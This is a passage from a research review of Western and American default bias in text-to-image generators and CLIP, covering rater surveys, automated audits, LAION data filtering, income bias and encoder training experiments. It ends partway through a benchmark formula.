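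The researchers then generated 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts in each of eight countries. They and 16 other people rated the pictures of their own countries. Every prompt named a place, so the pictures show what persisted despite that but don't measure the default for plain prompts. Raters judged almost three quarters of the pictures stereotypical. American details such as US school buses appeared in pictures of other countries, and Mexican participants saw the influence of the Pixar film *Coco* in the decorations. Some pictures again replaced the requested culture with a neighbouring one, showing Swiss people in Bavarian lederhosen, for example.

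Raters from the same country did not always see the same problems. The only Swiss German rater marked down pictures with lederhosen as incoherent, while the French-speaking Swiss raters noticed nothing wrong. Agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, averaged 0.53 in the Pakistani group but −0.06 in the Nigerian one. With two or three outside raters per country, the differences between national averages mean little, and Kiden and colleagues treat them as a rough guide to patterns.

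Like the models of 2022, a system from 2025 produced Western scenes from plain prompts, and its pictures drifted towards America or a better-known neighbour for prompts that named a country or culture. No one appears to have repeated the 27-country survey on generators from 2025 or 2026, so the ranking that put India next to the United States still rests on two old models. Newer studies measure different things. *CuRe* (2025) had workers rate pictures of artefacts from their own region. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT Image 2 and other generators produced stereotyped pictures from neutral prompts, but it used a machine as the judge and did not measure which country the pictures resembled.

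Workshop participants had their own theories about where the pictures came from. When the prompt asked for African children, the pictures mostly showed them in schools, and one participant recognised the style of photographs distributed by the United Nations and aid organisations. Kiden and colleagues regard such discussions as essential for tracing the origin of a misrepresentation. They help produce hypotheses, since someone who knows the culture can recognise a kind of photograph that a researcher would overlook. But recognising a style doesn't establish that the training images caused it, because participants saw neither the training data nor the text that reached the encoder.

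This is harder with a web app than with a downloaded model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that image services revised users' prompts, and translated many of them into English, before the image model received them. Users could not turn this off. If Gemini also rewrites prompts, the bacon and eggs could have come from the rewriter. Kiden and colleagues also noticed that similar prompts entered close together gave suspiciously similar pictures, even for different users. They suspect the cause was a caching feature that Google introduced on 8 May 2025. The workshops had ended by then, so caching is more likely to have affected the 312 rated pictures than the breakfast pictures.

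### What a fair default would be

Most workshop participants objected to the Western breakfast, but some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default, provided it isn't always Western. Others proposed that the generator offer pictures from several settings, or choose one based on the person's location. A few thought it should decline when it has too little information. One example was canjeero, a Somali flatbread that a generator may confuse with chapati or Ethiopian injera.

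These proposals have different aims, and a single score can't measure them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give 3.5 to pictures of their own country and 2 to pictures of any other. A generator that drew all 27 countries in the survey equally often would score (3.5 + 26 × 2) / 27, or about 2.06, in every country. That is lower than the 2.39 that Basu and colleagues measured for the existing default. A generator that always drew the viewer's own country would score 3.5. A generator could therefore get a high average on their question by following the user's location, and its average could fall even as it became much more even-handed.

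Matching images to the user's location also has problems. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026) asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which three social identities matter most when they think about culture. Among their three, 48% chose religion or tradition, 36% chose nationality, and only 25% chose the area where they live. The question wasn't about pictures, but the answers suggest that a user's location is a poor guide to the culture they have in mind. Relying on location would also preserve the defaults within countries. If a generator gave every user in India its usual idea of an Indian wedding, the North Indian and upper-caste bias that Qadri and colleagues' participants described could become the national default.

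Offering a range of pictures avoids guessing what the user wants. Kiden and colleagues recommend that developers do this and also ask users for clarification. But the range has to suit the prompt. They recall that Gemini drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers in an earlier attempt to enforce diversity. Several pictures also can't include every culture. A participant from Myanmar said that almost every AI platform he tried failed to draw Rohingya people, even when he described them precisely. More varied responses to plain prompts would help him little until generators could draw the people he named.

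Another approach lets communities decide how they want to appear. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), three disability organisations in Kenya and the United States each assembled 400 photographs showing how their members wanted to be seen, and a community representative rated generated pictures against that standard. This makes it clear whose standard applies when a prompt names a community, but someone would still have to choose one for a prompt like "a wedding", which names none.

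## Automatic audits of plain and marked prompts

Surveys like the one by Basu and colleagues are rare because they need hundreds of people. In an automatic audit, software does most of the viewers' work, so researchers can score thousands of pictures and repeat the test on each new generator. They generate many pictures for each prompt on a fixed list. They then compare these with photographs from known places, or with the same generator's pictures for prompts that name a country. Alternatively, they use a vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and produces text, to answer questions about each picture.

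Software also makes it easy to judge enough pictures for stable results. *GeoDiv* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge qualities such as how affluent and well maintained a scene looks. It found that country rankings stabilized at 100 to 150 pictures for each object and country, many more than a survey can show each participant. But the software has its own biases, and each kind of comparison can detect only some defaults.

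### Everyday objects

*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first such audits and was based on real photographs. Its main reference set was GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects taken by residents of six world regions. The researchers selected 180 photographs of each of 27 objects from every region, about 29,000 in all, and had five generators produce as many pictures. The generators included Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and a system with the design of DALL-E 2. Inception v3, an object-recognition network, turned each picture into a vector.

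Let R be the photographs from one region and G the generated pictures. Around each photograph r, draw a ball B(r) that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other photographs. The two main measures are then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathbf{1}\Big[g\in\bigcup_{r\in R}B(r)\Big],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathbf{1}\big[B(r)\text{ contains some }g\in G\big].$$

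Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble at least one real photograph, and coverage is the share of real photographs that have a similar generated picture. A generator that drew the same steel cooker every time could have a precision of 100% and a coverage close to zero.

With plain prompts, such as "car", both measures were similar for all six regions. Overall, the generated pictures were no closer to the European or American photographs than to the others, which suggests that the generators did not draw European or American objects by default. Some individual objects showed gaps between regions, though not always for cultural reasons. Pictures from the prompt "dog" covered the West Asian photographs less well, apparently because more of those photographs showed dogs from above, lying by grass.

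This result is the main evidence against a general Western default, but the choice of objects probably explains much of it. Bags, toothbrushes and dogs look much the same in many countries, whereas the American lean in the 27-country survey was clearest for houses. GeoDE also requires the object to fill at least a quarter of the photograph, which leaves less room for the setting. A network that learned to recognise objects may capture little of the setting in any case. The audit shows that the default is weak or absent for some subjects, but it can't show whether this is true of weddings, which it didn't include.

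### The plain word "person"

The evidence of a default is stronger for pictures of people, although it relies on CLIP. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) generated 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each of 136 prompts. The plain prompt was "a front-facing photo of a person", and others added a gender, a continent or one of 27 countries. To compare two prompts, they averaged the cosine similarity of the CLIP vectors over all 2,500 pairs of pictures, with one picture from each prompt.

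The pictures from the plain prompts were most similar to those of a person from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and least similar to those of a person from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). Among continents, Europe scored highest (0.71), followed by North America (0.68), while Africa and Asia scored about 0.4. Prompts that named only a continent also defaulted to certain countries. The pictures of a person from Oceania resembled those of Australians and New Zealanders far more than those of Papua New Guineans, and the typical picture of a person from Asia looked most like the generator's pictures of a person from Japan.

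Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that these figures could reflect CLIP's biases instead of the generator's. They defend the choice by arguing that Stable Diffusion uses the same vectors, but using the same vectors would make the measurement less independent. It is also doubtful that the vectors match, since the generator uses only the text half of its CLIP model while the comparison needs the image half. They also describe the text encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses OpenCLIP.

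Their check by eye is more reassuring. They sorted pairs of pictures into five classes from "very similar" to "very dissimilar", and the classes closely followed the CLIP figures. They also saw light-skinned faces in the plain pictures, a finding that doesn't depend on CLIP. The ranking of individual countries does depend on it, and the 0.03 gap between the United States and Australia is too small to show whether the default person is American.

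### Plain scenes that look American and modern

The broadest recent test of plain prompts is *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), which Seo, Choi and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026. It covers China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts span eight categories (architecture, art, events, fashion, food, landscape, people and wildlife) and 36 subcategories, such as house, staple food, and bride and groom. Each prompt had a traditional version ("Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic"), a modern version ("Modern" in place of "Traditional") and a version that didn't specify a period. The researchers also generated pictures with no country in the prompt. They used five open generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [schnell], HiDream-I1-Dev, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1-Large.

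To compare countries, they took the CLIP vector of every picture, reduced it to two dimensions and sorted the pictures into clusters. Each country then had a list of proportions, p, giving the share of its pictures in each cluster. The similarity of countries a and b was the harmonic mean of two measures of overlap:

$$h_{ab}=\frac{2\,\cos(p_a,p_b)\,[1-\mathrm{JSD}(p_a,p_b)]}{\cos(p_a,p_b)+[1-\mathrm{JSD}(p_a,p_b)]}.$$

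The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical. Averaged over the five generators, the most similar pair was the plain prompts and the United States, with a similarity of 0.892 (95% interval 0.844 to 0.931). China and Korea followed at 0.888, then Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. Pictures of India were often closest to the American or plain ones, and India was also unexpectedly next to the United States in the 27-country survey.

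A second measure compared how close each picture was to the average "traditional" picture and the average "modern" one. Pictures from plain and American prompts leaned towards modern in all five generators, with average scores between −0.04 and −0.10. Average scores for the other five countries were between −0.03 and 0.04, mostly indistinguishable from zero. Naming Kenya or India therefore moved the scene away from the generator's default modern look. This fits the complaint from focus groups in South Asia that pictures of their countries looked decades out of date.

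Two dimensions are very few for describing images as varied as weddings, food and wildlife, and the vectors again came from CLIP. However, Seo and colleagues also print examples in which the images from plain and American prompts for a bride and groom, a chef and a farmer look almost the same, so the resemblance is visible without CLIP.

Their audit and that of Ghosh and Caliskan share a less obvious weakness. Both compare pictures from plain prompts with the generator's own pictures of the United States, not with photographs taken there. If adding "in the United States" to a prompt has little effect on a generator, the two sets will match regardless of what they show. The comparison shows that America is the country whose name changes the picture least. It does not show whether the pictures look like America, though American participants in the 27-country survey said that they did, to a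 moderate degree.

### What happens when the prompt names a place

Hall and colleagues found regional gaps when the prompt named a region, but not when it was plain. Measured against GeoDE, pictures for Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to have lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like surroundings, which were rare in the residents' photographs. Naming a country instead of a region made most generators' pictures more varied, but objects such as bags then often carried the country's flag.

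The choice of reference photographs can reverse such a finding. When Hall and colleagues switched to Dollar Street, a collection whose photographers sought out poor and remote places, naming Africa in the prompt improved the scores because the stereotyped pictures more closely resembled the collection's many photographs of poverty.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generally did worse than the older version 1.5 in this audit. Hall and colleagues suggest that extra training on attractive pictures moved version 2.1 away from ordinary photographs. But the text encoder and the training data had changed too, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible.

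In *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) tested more specific prompts. They listed 50 landmarks, 50 items of clothing and 50 foods for each of ten countries, and put each item's name and country into prompts such as "A panoramic view of {landmark} in {country}, realistic". Three people from each country compared pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with photographs from a web search. The researchers still needed people because similarity measures did poorly, and even the one they trained on these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with human judgement.

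The researchers expected better pictures for over-represented countries, meaning rich Western ones and powerful Asian ones, than for countries whose main languages have few digital resources. FLUX.1-dev's pictures were scored from 1 to 5 on how well they matched their descriptions. The United States and the United Kingdom had the highest scores for architecture, clothing and food. The lowest in each category were 2.28 for Azerbaijan's architecture, 1.54 for Ethiopian clothing and 1.55 for South Korean food.

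South Korea, which belongs to the over-represented group, isn't the only exception. China came last in all three categories for overall similarity in Stable Diffusion XL, while Azerbaijan's landmarks came first in Stable Diffusion 3. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Each country had three raters, who judged only their own country, so a strict panel could also lower a country's ranking. The study gives good evidence that FLUX.1-dev draws American and British things well, but much weaker evidence that a country's presence online explains the rest of the ranking.

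Pictures for a named country can also be realistic but monotonous. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) generated 250 pictures per object and country with Stable Diffusion 1.3. On average, real photographs were 2.7 times as diverse. *GeoDiv* also found that the photographs in GeoDE were more diverse than any generator's pictures, and that Flux's pictures were the least diverse.

### Correcting a picture by editing it

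A user whose generated image shows the wrong culture may ask an editing model to fix it. Seo and colleagues tested this by giving five editing models an instruction of the form "Change the image to represent {era} {subcategory} in {Country}" five times in a row. Seventeen experts, each judging only their own country, rated image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the average of those two ratings changed from the original picture to the fifth edit.

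| Country | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 Kontext | HiDream-E1.1 | Qwen-Image-Edit | NextStep-1-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | −2.4% | −58.4% | −63.4% | −64.0% | −64.2% |
| India | +0.9% | −28.1% | −23.6% | −19.1% | −31.2% |
| Kenya | −1.2% | −6.4% | −13.1% | −19.9% | −46.2% |
| Korea | +2.3% | −64.6% | −64.3% | −61.1% | −48.1% |
| Nigeria | −10.4% | −62.6% | −69.5% | −66.1% | −68.6% |
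| United States | −7.9% | −68.7% | −65.0% | −62.2% | −67.1% |

Over the same five edits, the CLIP score rose by 0.7% on average, so it did not reflect the decline. Stable Diffusion 3.5 looks like the safest editor, but it also changed the pictures least.

Seo and colleagues conclude that repeated editing erodes cultural detail. Their examples support this, since successive edits of a traditional wedding changed colours and ornaments more than anything specific to the country or period. The ratings are harder to interpret because they combine culture with image quality, and they fell as much for American pictures as for Nigerian ones. Much of the fall may be general damage from editing a picture five times.

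The asymmetry was clearer in a different test, in which the researchers asked two image editors to transform a picture into the style of another country. If the target country was in Africa or Asia, the people in the picture often kept their original skin colour. The editors also tended to turn photographs into drawings or paintings for those countries, while pictures in "American" style stayed photographic. The word "style" may prompt a painting, but it had that effect mainly for countries other than the United States.

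### Newer generators

Audits of newer generators show no sign that the default has disappeared. *Exposing Blindspots* tested models from 2024 and 2025, and plain pictures were almost equally similar to American ones in all of them. One of the models, Qwen-Image, encodes prompts with a language model instead of CLIP, yet its plain pictures also leaned modern. This result, based on many more prompts, supports the earlier hint from Imagen that a generator can have the default without a CLIP text encoder.

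*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* reports a small experiment on FLUX.2-dev, which also reads prompts without CLIP. The researchers generated pictures for 280 everyday scenes, with and without the name of an English-speaking country in the prompt, and had a vision-language model describe them. Naming India added words such as "bindi" and "dhoti" to the descriptions. Naming the United States added no culturally distinctive words unless a language model had first rewritten the prompt, and the older Stable Diffusion XL behaved the same way. This result is consistent with an American default but is weak evidence for one, because words such as "kangaroo" for Australia and "pub" for Britain also appeared only after rewriting. The test may be poor at telling these countries apart.

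*IMPLICIT-Bench* tests four image generators, including two commercial systems from 2026, GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. All four drew a white couple when asked for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. The phrase "wedding dress" suggests a Western ceremony but doesn't specify anyone's race. For 1,831 plain prompts, a vision-language model rated how strongly each picture matched a known stereotype, from 0 to 5, and judged whether it fitted the prompt.

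| Generator | Stereotype score | Pictures that fitted the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2's pictures matched the prompt far more often than those of the 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3, but they were no less stereotyped. The stereotype scores are high partly because the benchmark kept only prompts for which Qwen-Image's pictures had already leaned towards the stereotype. That selection shouldn't favour either GPT Image 2 or Stable Diffusion 3. Nano Banana 2's score is less certain because the model returned no picture for 21% of requests, many of them about race or religion.

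Most of these stereotypes concern gender, profession and race. The benchmark includes 35 about nationality, but for these the machine judges could not identify either of the contrasted attributes in at least 86% of the pictures from plain prompts. Such judges may therefore miss a national default.

An explicit request doesn't always overcome a strong default either. When all three of Qwen-Image's pictures from a scene's plain prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. It still drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures where the prompt asked for the opposite.

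## What CLIP and its training data contain

Researchers can also look for possible sources of the Western default by examining the captioned pictures used to train CLIP and the generators, and by testing CLIP itself. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs on which it trained the original CLIP, so outsiders know only how it collected them. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, OpenAI searched the web for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. This cap kept popular subjects from dominating the dataset, but it did not balance countries within a subject. If "wedding" was one of the queries, all 20,000 pictures could have shown Western weddings.

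Most of what is known about such data comes from LAION, a non-profit organisation that built open datasets to imitate OpenAI's. Its volunteers took pictures and their alt text (the description a web page shows if a picture can't be displayed) from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 400 million pairs, and *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes one of 5.85 billion. In the larger dataset, 2.32 billion pairs have English captions, 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages, and 1.27 billion have captions whose language the software couldn't identify, often the names of products or places. Russian is the most common of the other languages, with 10.6% of the non-English part, followed by French, German, Spanish and Chinese.

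Stable Diffusion 1 was trained mainly on the English part, so its training data had little of that variety. Schuhmann and colleagues trained their reproductions of OpenAI's CLIP on LAION-400M and on the same English part.

Because it was trained on English, CLIP can barely match images to text in some scripts. *Babel-ImageNet* (2023) tests whether CLIP-type models can match photographs to labels in languages other than English. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model scored 16.1% in Indonesian and 11.5% in Catalan, which use the Latin alphabet, but less than 0.5% in Hebrew, Persian and Gujarati. The same model scores 63.3% with English labels on the full ImageNet test, but these scores are not directly comparable because the set of objects differs between languages.

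### Where the pictures come from

*Where Do Images Come From?* estimates which countries appear in three English-captioned datasets: the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned re-release of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. For each of 20 nouns, including "house", "kitchen" and "wedding dress", the researchers sampled up to a million image-caption pairs per dataset with the noun in the caption. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract place names, match them against a geographical database and assign a country. On 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand, this method had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.93. A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the object.

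The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that gave a location, African countries for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, how often a country appeared correlated far more strongly with its total GDP (0.84) than with its population (0.26) or GDP per head (0.22). In the 27-country survey, however, the scores for plain pictures correlated with population (0.64). The two studies cover different countries and nouns, but the mismatch is a reason not to assume that country counts alone explain which countries' surroundings the generators drew.

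Restricting the data to English captions greatly affects its geographic coverage. South America's share was 1.8% in the English captions but 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish ones, and Japan was the most frequent country in the Japanese ones.

Some imbalance is expected, since countries don't have equal numbers of houses or beaches. The researchers therefore compared Re-LAION with outside statistics for eight of the nouns. For houses, 47.5% of countries had less than two thirds of their real-world share. The United States was consistently over-represented.

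These counts leave out captions that give no location, which matter most for plain prompts. Such captions made up 55.1% of Re-LAION's English part, and a much higher share for some indoor scenes.

| Noun | Captions with no location (Re-LAION, English) |
|---|---|
| Hotel | 16.8% |
| Flag | 19.8% |
| House | 37.1% |
| Car | 66.8% |
| Kitchen | 83.0% |
| Living room | 84.8% |

A caption such as "modern kitchen with island" resembles a plain prompt much more than "kitchen in Nairobi" does, but the origin of pictures with such captions is unknown. If Americans are less likely than Kenyans to name their country when they caption a kitchen, the American share of the unlocated pictures will be higher than the study's figures suggest. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar habit with gender. Testing for it with countries would require locating pictures from their content, which the study's researchers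 had no reliable way to validate on web data.

The same study also found that Stable Diffusion 1.3 tended to draw cars in India as old and dilapidated, although the training pictures of Indian cars were much more varied. The composition of the data doesn't explain this distortion, so some of the stereotyping must arise during or after training.

### How CLIP selected the generators' data

LAION filtered its web images with CLIP before any generator trained on them, discarding each image-caption pair whose CLIP score fell below a threshold. DataComp, a later benchmark for comparing data-filtering methods, adopted the same approach.

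| Dataset | CLIP model used as the filter | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | OpenAI's CLIP | 0.30 |
| LAION-5B, English captions | OpenAI's ViT-B/32 | 0.28 |
| LAION-5B, all other captions | A multilingual CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.26 |
| DataComp | OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 0.243 |

LAION's researchers chose the 0.30 threshold by looking at samples, while DataComp's filter keeps the top 30% of pairs. Scores aren't comparable between CLIP models. For example, the top 30% of DataComp's pool starts at 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and at 0.243 with ViT-L/14. LAION-5B's filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs.

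Bias in the encoder and bias in the data are therefore not independent. If CLIP failed to connect a picture of a Yoruba wedding with its caption, the filter removed the pair and Stable Diffusion never trained on it. The developers of version 1 also continued its training on pictures that had scored well with an aesthetic predictor built on CLIP's vectors. Version 2 switched to OpenCLIP, but that encoder still depended on the filter, which had also selected its training pairs. *CuRe* uses "generative entanglement" for a related problem, in which researchers judge generators with a CLIP model trained on the same LAION pictures.

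Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that LAION-5B inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes how such biases can compound when a model filters its own training data, because it tends to keep the examples that confirm what it has already learned.

### What the filter removes

The best evidence on the filter's effects comes from Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*. They applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million unfiltered pairs and compared what went in with what came out. If a group makes up a share $s_g$ of the pool and a fraction $r_g$ of its pairs passes, its share afterwards is

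$$s'_g=\frac{s_g\,r_g}{\sum_h s_h\,r_h}.$$

English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. This implies that English made up about 57% of the filtered data (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30) and that only about 20% of the other pairs passed. Spanish, Dutch, French and other Western European languages came next after English. Hong and colleagues describe "exclusion amplification", in which groups already rare in the pool also passed at lower rates.

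Geography showed a similar pattern. The national web domains with the lowest pass rates were mostly non-Western, and American and British news sites passed far more often than news sites elsewhere. Grouping websites by where they were hosted gave the same result, though a site may be hosted outside its own country.

Not all of this applies to Stable Diffusion. DataComp's filter used an English CLIP for captions in every language, whereas LAION used a multilingual CLIP for non-English ones. *WAON* (2025), which presents a Japanese dataset, suggests that multilingual CLIP may still underrate image-caption pairs specific to Japanese culture. But the more relevant comparison for Stable Diffusion 1 is between Western and non-Western sources within English text, where Hong and colleagues found smaller gaps that were only sometimes present.

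The filter also didn't simply favour white faces. In a sample of about 11,000 pictures with a single face, the pictures were grouped by which faces in a reference database were nearest according to CLIP's vectors. Those grouped as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those grouped as White, Latino and Black. White faces made up two thirds of the sample before filtering and were still the majority afterwards. Because the groups are based on CLIP's vectors, they may not match how the people pictured would describe themselves.

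Hong and colleagues make no causal claim. Sites in some countries may have better alt text, in which case an unbiased filter would also keep more of their pictures. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rates of any category of website, probably because their captions describe the picture in detail.

### Household income and country

A more controlled test uses pictures whose contents people have already labelled. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used Dollar Street, which contains 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries and the monthly income of each household. They measured how similar each photograph was to a sentence such as "This is a photo of a toilet", and averaged the results by income.

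| Household income per month | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 to $195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| $195 to $685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| $694 to $1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| $2,001 to $19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

All three models gave the poorest homes the lowest scores and the top two groups almost equal scores. For each topic, the researchers then used ViT-B/32 to retrieve as many photographs as there were correct ones. It missed 86.5% of the correct photographs from the poorest quarter of homes. For "toilet paper", it found 86.5% of the correct photographs from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Seven of the ten countries with the worst results were African.

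Many of CLIP's misses are understandable. The photographs from poor homes labelled "toilet paper" show leaves, grass, newspaper or water, and Nwatu and colleagues say they would expect CLIP to do badly on these. Income and country also overlap in the collection, so the results by country don't isolate culture. The test does establish that CLIP's vector for "toilet paper" lies much nearer to images of the rich world's version than to images of the alternatives.

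ViT-B/32 also filtered LAION-5B's English captions, and a threshold can turn a small difference in average scores into a large difference in how many pictures pass. If scores followed a bell curve with the averages in the table and a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure), about 22% of pictures from the upper-middle group would pass a threshold of 0.28, but only 6% from the poorest. Real captions could narrow this gap, since someone who posts a picture of a leaf used as toilet paper may well call it a leaf. The picture would then pass, but a generator would learn nothing from it about toilet paper.

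### What English-only training does to the encoder

None of these comparisons varies CLIP's training data alone. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) varied only the training data, but they used SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP with a different loss. Their data came from WebLI, Google's collection of web images and captions, which covers 109 languages according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026). They trained some models on the image-caption pairs with English captions, some on the global data in its original languages, and some on the global data with all captions machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three of each kind to measure chance variation.

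| Test (accuracy or recall) | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks worldwide | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| GeoDE (everyday objects) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| MaRVL (concepts from five languages) | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

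English-only training gave the best results on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries, and the worst on the four more diverse tests. A developer who chose data by ImageNet accuracy would therefore discard pictures that improve results on the diverse tests. The English-only models also tended to mistake non-Western landmarks for Western ones, for example Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower. On Dollar Street, the gap between the poorest and richest homes was 32.5 points with English-only data and 27.4 with the translated global data, so most of the gap remained without the language filter.

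All the captions in the translated version are in English, so its advantage over the English-only models must come from the additional pictures and what their captions mention. Pouget and colleagues also tested how much information the image encoder alone retains about where a picture was taken, by fitting a simple classifier to its vectors with up to 25 example pictures per country. On GeoDE, the classifier identified the right country for 23.2% of pictures when the encoder was trained on English-only data and for 36.5% when it was trained on translated global data.

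That loss is more directly relevant to DALL-E 2, which generates a CLIP image vector and then turns it into a picture, than to Stable Diffusion, which uses only CLIP's text encoder. CLIP's text and image encoders are trained together, so the text encoder probably loses some of the same distinctions, but the study did not connect any of its encoders to a generator. Recognising a foreign landmark is also a different task from choosing what to draw for "a tower". The results fit the theory's prediction that better data would help an encoder with unfamiliar concepts, but they do not show how it would affect the images generated from plain prompts.

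Developers can remove the language filter and still screen pairs in other ways. When Pouget and colleagues used a similarity filter trained on global pictures to discard about 60% of the data, models trained on the translated global data still outperformed those trained on the English data on Dollar Street, landmarks and GeoDE. The order of training also mattered. Models that began with translated global data and finished on English pairs recognised more landmarks than English-only models without losing accuracy on ImageNet.

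### How much of the bias the data predict

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to linking a dataset's contents to the behaviour of models. It covers the 376 million image-text pairs of LAION-400M that were still online in September 2022. The researchers used an object detector to find the people in each picture and dropped the smallest figures, which left almost 200 million figures in 108 million pictures.

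The researchers had three vision-language models label several million samples for perceived gender and race or ethnicity, and kept only those on which the models agreed, with a looser rule for pictures showing both genders. They trained classifiers on these samples, then used the classifiers to label the whole dataset. Two people checked 648 pictures. Their agreement with the classifiers (0.638, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was almost as high as their agreement with each other (0.654), which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the categories themselves.

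About 42% of the people appeared to be men and 35% women. About 28% appeared to be white, four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier marked the race of more than half as unclear, so white people were a majority of those it could assign to a group.

The researchers next asked whether such imbalances carry over into models. For each of some 2,600 words for roles and traits, such as "sailor", they took the pictures whose captions contained the word and that showed only men or only women, and computed the share showing women. For CLIP, they measured how much closer the word's vector c was to pictures of women, F, than to pictures of men, M:

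$$d(c)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\mathrm{stdev}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}.$$

Researchers generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 and counted the women in them. A straight line fitted to the gender shares in the training data accounted for 63% to 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's bias between words. For CLIP, it accounted for 57% to 71%, depending on the test pictures. Curved fits added at most three percentage points.

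The 60% to 70% figure measures how well the data predict the differences in bias between words, not how much of the bias the data caused. It doesn't depend on the overall scale of the bias, so a model that exactly doubled every small skew in its data would fit perfectly. The figure also doesn't show how much each part of Stable Diffusion contributed. The generator could have learned the association with "sailor" from LAION's pictures, or received it from a text encoder that OpenAI had trained on similar ones. The result for CLIP is easier to interpret because the models tested had learned from LAION-400M itself. It is good evidence that an encoder picks up the skews of its captioned pictures.

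These figures all concern gender. Girrbach and colleagues tried the same analysis for race and ethnicity but call the results inconclusive, because too few of the words occurred often enough with people who weren't white. They did not try it for countries or cultures. *Where Do Images Come From?* gives country counts for 20 nouns but does not test whether those counts predict which countries a generator's default images resemble.

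## Tests of whether generators know a concept in other languages

*Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models* (Saxon and Wang, 2023) introduces CoCo-CroLa, a benchmark that tests concept coverage in languages other than English. It uses single nouns because a generator that can't draw a dog also can't draw a dog on the moon.

The researchers collected common English words from television captions and novels, added labels from an image-recognition dataset, and translated everything with four commercial services. They kept a noun only if BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge graph, confirmed its translation in every language. After they removed some nouns by hand, 193 remained in English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Indonesian. The prompt was always "a photograph of" the noun, and each generator drew ten pictures per noun in each language. *Lost in Translation?*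 (2024) examines how translation errors can still distort such a test.

### One noun in four languages

OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-B/32) turned every picture into a vector. Let $a_i$ be the vectors of the n pictures for a noun in the test language, $b_j$ those for the same noun in English, and $o_j$ those of m pictures for other nouns in the test language, all scaled to length one. The three main scores are then

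$$\text{self-consistency}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\cdot a_j,$$

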